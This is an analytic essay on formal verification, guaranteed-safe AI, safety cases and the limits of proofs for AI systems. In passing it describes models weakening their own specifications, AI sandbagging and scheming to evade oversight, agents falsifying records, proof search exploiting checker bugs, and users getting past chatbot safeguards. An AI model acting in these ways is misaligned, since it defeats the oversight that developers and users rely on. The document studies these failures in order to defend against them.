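When proofs take little effort to produce, the risk shifts to what they assume. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify some of its cryptography, incorrect proofs failed the check, and people hardly had to supervise the work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs, because people had to confirm that each formal statement matched what the original paper meant. That effort exposed a technical error in 30 pages of dense mathematics.

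A wrong specification can go unnoticed for a long time. ML-KEM, defined in the American standard FIPS 203, is a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. The company Cryspen publishes an implementation with formal proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that Cryspen's specification had computed a different function from the standard since August 2024. It also reported that the project's settings made the proof tool accept one module without a proof, so no one had checked that part of the code against the specification, although a status file listed it as done. A complete proof attempt would have failed and revealed the discrepancy if the code followed the standard, but it would have succeeded and certified the error if the code contained it too.

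Symbolic Software is one side of a public dispute. On the other side, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Cryspen always explains to users what it verifies, against which specifications and under which assumptions, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer. Both sides thus agree that "formally verified" means little without a list of what the proofs cover.

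AI can write specifications too. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that this can give developers a false sense of security. A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification. Language models did this in Moon and Varshney's experiment when they left a safety record empty.

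The checker may also be wrong. In the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs, because a program that keeps trying until something passes could exploit one without anyone intending it. A human author would notice that the proof made no sense. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Running a proof through all of them takes little work compared with finding it.

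Even a valid proof of the right property may cover less of the system than its users assume. Succinct and the security firm Nethermind set out to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Cody Gunton later wrote that the work had established strong properties for certain parts, but that people had since found gaps beyond the known limitations. FlashProve has a similar weakness. It exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs, and its developers do not promise that all three agree, so a person has to compare them.

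Hardware raises the same problem at a lower level. The mathematical model of a chip usually describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks in which a program works out another program's secrets from small differences in timing. A theorem that one program cannot read another's memory can hold in the model while the real chip leaks that memory's contents. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, also notes that a proof does not protect against faulty hardware or user mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the verified code.

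### Flaws in three trusted components

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) gives new evidence about the state of components that people already rely on. It concerns bugs in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes can miss them. The researchers had Claude review code, or try to argue informally that it was correct and look for places where the argument failed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the flaws they found.

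| Component | Its job | What the researchers found | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Reject programs that could misuse memory, unless the programmer marks the code as unsafe | Several dozen problems, one of which let entirely "safe" code use memory that the program had already released | Maintainers were working on a patch for that problem |
| Linux eBPF verifier | Admit only safe extension programs to the kernel | More than 100 bugs | Maintainers had patched the one that Anthropic described |
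| Caliptra | Act as a chip's root of trust, which checks the chip's firmware before it runs | A flaw in the update process that could let unverified firmware run | Patched |

The Rust compiler and the eBPF verifier are checkers that people use because they are supposed to be sound. The Rust bug in the table made the compiler approve an unsafe program, so compiling is slightly weaker evidence of safety than programmers believed. The Caliptra flaw is more serious for plans like Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which secure hardware runs code only if it comes with a valid proof, because whoever controls the firmware can skip that check.

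These components had not gone through a proof like seL4's, so their flaws do not refute formal verification. The flaws are a reason to verify the checkers themselves. They also show how much depends on knowing which rule the code should follow. In a separate test on 21 known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 8 by informal proof when it had only the source code. It found all 21 when the researchers also told it the rule, so its difficulty was in working out rules that nobody had written down.

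### Attacks that proofs prevent and choices they leave open

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on patching each vulnerability before someone exploits it. A patch removes one bug, but a proof of memory safety rules out every buffer overflow in the code it covers, including those no one has discovered. Even an AI agent that was better than any human at finding flaws would find no buffer overflows there. It would have to attack something outside the proof, such as the chip's timing, an unverified driver or a person with a password.

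The case for formal proof is strong for small components with clear jobs, such as a microkernel, a handshake or a file decoder, but weaker for a whole data centre. An attacker needs only one unverified component that offers a way in. The first proofs may therefore bring less protection than one would expect from their number, unless developers choose to verify the components that separate an agent from everything else.

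Other harms do not require an attack on the software. If the clinic's assistant has permission to send e-mail, it can tell a patient's employer about her biopsy, and a verified operating system will deliver the message correctly. Proofs about the kernel do not cover what the assistant writes or why. Proofs about the consequences of an action also need a mathematical description of the world, and the British research agency ARIA is funding tools for such descriptions.

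Verified infrastructure helps most where a model has little access. A model in a sandbox usually has to exploit a software flaw before it can do damage outside. But users give deployed agents access to their mail, files and accounts, which the agents can misuse without exploiting a flaw.

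## Guarantees about effects in the world

The proof about the heater program covers the settings it sends but not the temperature of the room. To prove anything about consequences, engineers need a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's actions change its surroundings. Some researchers want to make such proofs a condition for running powerful AI. Critics reply that nobody can describe human bodies or societies well enough for the proofs to mean much.

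### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, is the main statement of the idea. It defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one with three components besides the AI itself. The world model predicts what will follow from an output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the output, or the whole system, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check. The AI may remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if they pass verification.

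Suppose an AI system chooses the heater's settings, and the specification is that the room must never be hotter than 30 degrees. Let T be the room's temperature, U the temperature outdoors and x the setting. A simple world model is that every hour the room loses a share k of the difference between T and U, while each unit of the setting adds half a degree:

new T = T − k(T − U) + 0.5x

Nobody knows k exactly, since it depends on draughts and open doors, but a surveyor has established that it lies between 0.2 and 1. The verifier approves only settings from 0 to 8. If the room starts at 30 degrees or less and U never exceeds 10, the room never gets too hot:

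1. Suppose T is at most 30 at the start of some hour. The formula equals (1 − k)T + kU + 0.5x, so the new T is at most 30(1 − k) + 10k + 4, which is 34 − 20k.
2. Since k is at least 0.2, this is at most 30. The same argument then applies to the next hour, and to every hour after it.

At the heater's old limit of 10, the room could have approached 35 degrees.

The model contains a range for k but no probabilities within it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Knightian uncertainty, and they want world models to handle it alongside ordinary probabilities. For example, weather records might imply that the chance of U exceeding 10 this winter is at most one in a million. The verifier can then prove that

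P(the room exceeds 30 degrees this winter | world model) ≤ 10<sup>−6</sup>

The framework aims to bound the probability of violating the specification, given the model. Ideally, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the public deliberate on how much risk to accept.

Each component is graded on its own scale by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are independent, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

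| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People's intuitive judgements | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
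| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
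| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

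A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The heater reaches level 10 with a world model and a specification at about level 3, because its task is so narrow. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a much higher-level specification and a world model that predicts what people do with its advice.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the heater's world model is wrong. Perhaps builders have insulated the walls since the survey, so that k is now 0.1 and the room could approach 50 degrees. In the worst case, the room overheats whenever the model is wrong. The probability of overheating is then at most

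0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This total is about 1 in 100, or 10,000 times the proved figure. Improving the proved figure to one in a billion would barely change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Some model errors are harmless. If a wrong model led to overheating in only 1 in 1,000 cases, the total would be about 1 in 90,000, but someone would have to justify the 1 in 1,000 figure too.

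The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A plan that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps and 37% for 10,000.

They propose including doubts about the model in the model, so that the verifier would report a probability of 1% instead of one in a million. They also recommend comparing the model's predictions with what happens. A thermometer would show the insulated room warming faster than any permitted value of k allows, and a monitor could then switch the heater off. This works because the room warms slowly and the heater is safe when off. Where harm is sudden or irreversible, monitoring may not reveal that the model is wrong until the harm has happened.

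### The case for requiring proofs

Users can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on this, because even an AI system far more intelligent than its users cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. A persuasive system might talk a human reviewer into approving a dangerous plan for a power grid, but a correct proof checker would reject any invalid proof that the plan is safe. The users would still have to trust the specification and the world model, but they could inspect both before asking the AI for anything.

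Tegmark and Omohundro propose building such checks into physical devices, first nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run AI. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate, so the attackers would have to defeat every check.

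Testing becomes less reliable as AI improves. More capable attackers may find failures that testers missed, and more capable models may recognise when they are being tested. Powerful AI is also likely to change the world, making the conditions of use less like those in the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even in 2022, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

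Proofs about the world could also be easier than proofs about the AI. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and it may likewise be easier to model a system's surroundings than to work out how a huge neural network makes decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this will vary between domains. Where the surroundings are easier to model, developers could also reuse one world model and one specification for many AI systems, which would spread the work of building them.

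In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared AI with medicines, which companies may not sell without quantitative evidence of safety, and argued that the law should require quantitative safety bounds for artificial general intelligence. He also described a small success in which software analysed a neural network that had learned to add numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same, and proved the program correct for all numbers. Most of what people want from AI lacks an exact specification like the one for addition. Drug companies also get their evidence from trials rather than proofs, so the comparison supports requiring a safety bound more than it supports requiring a proof of one.

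### Bounding harm over many theories

In the heater example, someone had to guess the 1% chance that the model was wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start with many rival world models, which they call theories, and use data to decide how much weight to give each one.

Suppose each member of a committee believes a different theory, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most worried member considers an action safe enough, it must be safe enough according to the correct theory. But one member with absurd fears could then block everything, so the committee should ignore theories that the data have made implausible. Bayes' rule measures how plausible a theory is given the data. This probability is proportional to the theory's initial probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to what happened.

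Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 90% |

The method goes down the list from the most probable theory and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With α at 10%, the method keeps A and B but drops C, which has 5% of the total, so the bound is 2%. With α at 4%, it also keeps C, the bound rises to 90%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

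Let p be the true theory's probability before any data arrived, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step and the bound is never too low. This holds even if the agent's own actions affect the data it receives. But if there are 1,000 equally likely theories and δ is 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000, so the guardrail must account for harms predicted by some very improbable theories.

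If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, a single cautious theory is eventually enough, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent that acts in the world seldom gets such data.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The agent had up to 25 turns to collect rewards, but the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined the average reward for each lever. With α close to zero, the guardrail allowed few explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The theorem gives a meaningful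 guarantee here only if α is below about 1 in 1,000, which is low enough that the agent loses most of its usefulness.

Even a guardrail given the true rule failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed any action with up to a 10% risk of causing one, because 25 actions at 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The method can account for tampering with records. As long as the records are accurate, the theory "this action causes harm" fits the data exactly as well as the theory "this action causes recorded harm". An agent guided only by the second theory could avoid recorded harm by falsifying the records. When α is small enough, the list keeps both theories, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

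The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start. This was easy to ensure for the gambling machine, but nobody can list theories of the real world and be sure that one of them is exactly right. Calculating the probabilities for rich theories is also too slow, so Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them, which would turn the proved bound into an estimate from another learned component. They acknowledge that these networks will make errors and that the agent might learn to exploit them.

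### ARIA's programme and its change of course

In 2024 the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to put the framework into practice. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning; and applications. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verified component between the AI and the world.

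ARIA replaced this plan in May 2026. Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis. First, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million budget to the tools. Presumably, general-purpose models had become good enough that training special ones was no longer worthwhile. Second, an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

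The new tools should let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together, for example in a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. ARIA also wants a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and chance, such as power grids and medical devices. AI would search for certificates, which are statements that imply the desired property and are much easier to check than to find. In the heater example, the certificate is that a room at 30 degrees or less will still be at 30 degrees or less an hour later. People would mainly audit the specifications and assumptions.

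Ammann describes what the programme intends to demonstrate by the end of 2027, but reports no finished tool or verified application from its first two years. Her evidence that the approach can work includes an earlier American military programme, in which verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries now also support ARIA's bet that AI can do much of the work. All this evidence concerns software, but the programme still plans to move on to physical systems, where it would test the original claim that a proof can limit an AI's effects on the world.

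### Incomplete rules and unknown starting points

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of these proposals in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds attacked them in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Omohundro replied separately. Ammann and Omohundro had both worked on the framework they defended.

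Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for the real world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain design errors, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. A broken transistor or an unexpected gust could still have destroyed it.

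Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. The heater's model, for example, gives limits for the room's temperature without predicting it. Omohundro adds that physicists know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable design rules for bridges. He also notes that a proof does not require a full simulation. For example, the total energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far the weight can move.

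These replies are convincing where a few measurable quantities determine whether a system is safe, but weaker elsewhere. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, where three imaginary springs stood in for the soft rubber of the bat. The robot could win matches against people, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The example therefore shows that a simplified model can be useful, but doesn't show that it can be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the fundamental laws of physics are not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from those laws alone.

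The heater's model is informative, and it is sound if the survey is right. The monitor is still useful because the survey might be wrong. The heater is therefore a small counterexample to both claims made by a reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who objected that it was "risible" to expect sound models that are also informative, and that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. For large systems, nobody has yet given an example of a model that is both sound and informative.

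Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs detailed measurements of its starting state, which nobody can obtain. Ammann answers that such measurements are necessary only for exact predictions. The heater's proof requires that the room start at 30 degrees or less, which a cheap thermometer can establish. The objection therefore fails for systems that tend to settle into a stable state. It still applies where a small unmeasured difference, such as a patient's unknown allergy, changes the outcome.

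### What kind of guarantee, and for how long

According to Dickson, supporters of the framework promise a failure rate of zero when engineers can at best estimate failure rates. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the framework allows specifications that contain probabilities, and Ammann lists several kinds of proof that lie between certainty and an estimate, such as a proof that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. This is a fair defence of the 2024 paper, but Dickson's criticism does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's promise of making sure that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

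He also expects any guarantee to hold only for short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be true but argues that short guarantees can be enough. An AI controller could run for a limited time and then hand over to a safe backup unless the verifier approved it again. The verifier would only need to prove that the backup could still take over, as with the robot's shield. This answers the objection for cars and heaters, which have a safe state within reach, but not for an AI system that has published instructions for a weapon, since it cannot return to a safe state.

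Dickson also doubted whether AI would become good enough at formal methods in time to help. Claude's recent proofs have weakened this objection for software. They have weakened it less for physical systems, because checking whether a world model is accurate still takes experiments and cannot be done with a proof assistant.

### Proving a DNA sequence harmless

Some laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and others make it with their own machines. An attacker could use such a machine to build a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include DNA synthesis among their example uses of the framework. An AI system would verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a cautious limit, using a world model that describes how molecular structures cause disease.

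Hatfield-Dodds responded that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, and predicting the effects of a new sequence would also require quantum chemistry on an enormous scale. Dickson noted that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

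Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. For every sequence *s*,

makes(*s*) → permitted(*s*)

Checking this requires only comparing strings, so engineers could prove it with existing methods. The exception is protecting the machine against physical tampering, which is difficult.

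The permitted list is a sensible proposal, but the proof would show only that a sequence is on the list. The belief that the sequence is harmless would rest on the board's judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper also described design software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", which is a much stronger claim. With a permitted list, researchers would need approval for each new sequence, and they often want sequences that nobody has made before. An attacker might also order several permitted pieces and join them, unless the board had considered every combination.

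Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson's objection therefore rules out the general proof of harmlessness but not the narrower machine. Dalrymple and colleagues list a similar device, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, among the easier early projects. This synthesiser would be less restrictive than one limited to a permitted list, but it would not prevent someone from making a new pathogen.

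### People in the world model

Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as manipulation and disinformation, depend on how humans react. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them.

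This can work if people have only a few relevant options. A model for a self-driving car can allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the car can keep far enough away to be safe in every case. Text is much harder. Suppose the clinic wants to prove that its assistant's messages never lead a nurse to harm a patient. If the model allows the nurse to do anything after reading a message, no message is provably safe. If the model excludes some of her reactions, the proof depends on a claim about psychology that may be false, and a manipulative system would look for cases where the claim fails. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology.

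The specification is just as difficult. People disagree about what counts as harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that once a capable system optimises for an easily measured substitute, that substitute may stop tracking real harm. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles to specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. One argument is that even simplified forms of a task called semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Like the proof about ReLU networks, this result concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out guarantees for particular systems. The lack of an agreed definition of harm is a more immediate obstacle, which faster computers will not remove.

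To address such worries, Omohundro proposes protecting the targets rather than proving that the AI is harmless. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that does not leak secrets. Engineers can specify these properties without predicting what an attacker will do. He also includes social institutions that resist manipulation, but those would require a model of human behaviour that nobody has.

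## Building a safety case from partial evidence

A company that wants to use an AI agent usually has several kinds of evidence, none of which covers the whole system. It may have a proof about the runtime monitor and test results for the model, but may know only from experience how quickly staff react to an alarm. A safety case combines such evidence into one argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do so. "Safe enough" here means that the risk is acceptable, so a safety case can succeed without guaranteeing safety.

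### A safety case for a refund agent

To build a safety case, engineers start with a top claim, divide it into subclaims that together imply it, and give evidence for each. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of this argument. Engineers can answer it with more evidence or change the system so that the defeater no longer applies. If neither is possible, someone has to explicitly accept the remaining risk.

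Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and decides whether to pay. It receives about 1,000 requests a day and approves about 400, averaging £40 each. A monitor written in ordinary code checks each refund before the money leaves the shop's account. The top claim is that wrong refunds will cost the shop less than £50,000 over the next three months.

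| Subclaim | Basis | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays out more than £20,000 in one day | Proved, for the monitor's code | Someone gives the agent a second way to pay, such as gift vouchers |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests lead to a wrong refund | Tested, with no wrong refunds in 3,000 past requests drawn at random | Customers start to make different requests, or the staff who checked the results overlooked errors |
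| If someone finds a way to trick the agent, staff switch it off within two days and leave it off | Judgement, supported by one drill | The fraud is too small to attract attention |
| Wrong refunds have no other important cause | Judgement | Somebody thinks of one |

The step from the subclaims to the top claim is simple arithmetic:

1. Ordinary requests lead to at most one wrong refund a day on average. Over 90 days, at £40 each, these cost up to £3,600.
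2. A trick costs at most two days' refunds, or £40,000.
3. Nothing else matters, so the total is at most about £43,600.

The proof covers only the daily limit. The top claim also depends on staff reacting within two days, and one drill is weak evidence that they will. The shop therefore can't call the top claim proved.

A patient fraudster who got 25 wrong refunds a day could take £1,000 a day, or £90,000 in three months, without coming near the daily limit. The shop could have staff recheck 50 randomly chosen refunds every day. If 25 of the day's 400 refunds are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The shop would also need evidence for the subclaim that staff will recognise it as wrong. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses need a separate claim, because this one doesn't count wrongful refusals as losses.

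### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

The shop might also put three language models in a fraudster's way. One screens incoming messages, another decides on the refund, and a third reviews the decision. Suppose each misses one fraudulent request in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same request with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a false story that every model finds convincing. This happens in a tenth of 1 in 100 requests, or 1 in 1,000. The other failures remain independent, so the total is

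0.001 + 0.009<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 1/1,000

The shared cause makes the result about 1,000 times worse and accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. A fourth model with the same weakness would hardly help. Even if only one failure in 100 had a shared cause, the three models together would miss about 1 in 10,000 fraudulent requests.

To bring the total failure rate down to two in a million, no more than one in 10,000 of a model's failures could have a shared cause. By the rule of three, the shop could show this with 30,000 failures of one model, none of them shared. At one failure per 100 attempts, that takes three million fraudulent requests. Testing all three models together to show a failure rate below one in a million would take just as many, so the shop saves no tests by assuming independence and then checking it. It needs reasons from the design to believe that the safeguards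 fail from different causes.

Such reasons are hard to find for similar models. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and a company may use copies of one model as both agent and reviewer. A message that fools one copy will probably fool the others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that AI systems have more "common-mode correlation" than human employees, meaning they are more likely to fail together. How much more likely depends on the models and the task, so the figure of one failure in ten is only an illustration.

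It is more reasonable to assume that safeguards fail independently when they work in different ways. The monitor's daily limit doesn't depend on what customers write, so nothing they write can make it allow a larger payment. A person who reviews refunds may also catch what the models miss, but less often if she sees only the agent's summary of each case.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

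The safety case in that review concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Google DeepMind did not try to show that the model had no harmful goals. It argued instead that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such goals:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans. It also needs situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is monitoring it.
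2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks meant to require these abilities.

Six reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it and listed their concerns separately, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out how the system could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim and a chance for the company to comment on their draft.

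Many of the gaps concerned what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean one research group or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it only as research.

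In the first step of its argument, DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, and that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

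Both incidents were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single bad change can pass ordinary checks and do severe harm even when nobody tries to hide it. A scheming model with access to such updates might only need to make its sabotage look like a mistake.

The reviewers considered DeepMind's tests moderately good evidence that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. This was partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. Sandbagging also makes the second step of the argument less robust than it looks. That step requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, but sandbagging could make both sets of tests misleading. It is a shared cause of failure, like the story that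 fools all three of the shop's models.

The reviewers recommended that developers state which decision a safety case supports, exactly which system and surroundings it covers, and which parts they consider weakest. Developers should also state how long the case is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it sooner. These limits matter because the case relies on the system lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes a product more useful. Reviewers should work out the risks themselves before reading the developer's list. If some evidence has to stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

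The reviewers also argued that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about how the company develops and supervises it. This is a demanding standard for a document that may have been only research. The reviewers had no access to DeepMind's unpublished analyses, some of which might fill the gaps. They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly, and wrote that the shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field.

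### Making understanding part of the case

A complete and well-argued safety case does not help much if the person who approves the system doesn't understand it. In the past, writing a good case was evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett and a fellow reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, think that time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened that link. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), they and their colleagues tried out a method that makes understanding an explicit claim with its own evidence.

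The method requires an account of the decision, the reasons for framing it that way, the system in its surroundings, and the justification for calling the system safe. Whoever writes the account must show that the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and fits what is known from other sources. They must also list its "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but true enough for the decision. One in the refund case is the assumption that every wrong refund costs the £40 average.

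The decision-maker then writes a personal statement, a small safety case claiming that her understanding is sufficient. To support that claim, she has to show that she can explain the account, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. In the refund agent example, someone might ask the shop's director what would happen if the agent could also issue vouchers. If she answers that the £20,000 limit would still protect the shop, she has not understood what the proof covers.

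Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They also applied it to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much greater. They found the method usable in both cases and reported that working through it changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. RobotCorp, for instance, has to consider code in products it has already shipped, since withdrawing the agent does not remove that code.

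The trial does not show that the method improves decisions, because Barrett and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone. They were also assessing a method they had helped to develop. Their remark that companies need safety cases for the models they buy is easier to act on. RobotCorp and the shop both have to base their arguments on a model made by someone else, and developers do not currently supply safety cases for their models.

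### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A developer may need a safety case long before customers use a model, because an agent in training can already attack other systems. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, treat such cases as an aspiration and recommend requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

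The guidelines' technical safeguards are training that discourages harmful behaviour, containment in sandboxes, and live monitoring. The Indian Express reports that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. Automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well but is less useful for monitoring.

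The fullest account of who would judge the case comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. The process has several steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond.
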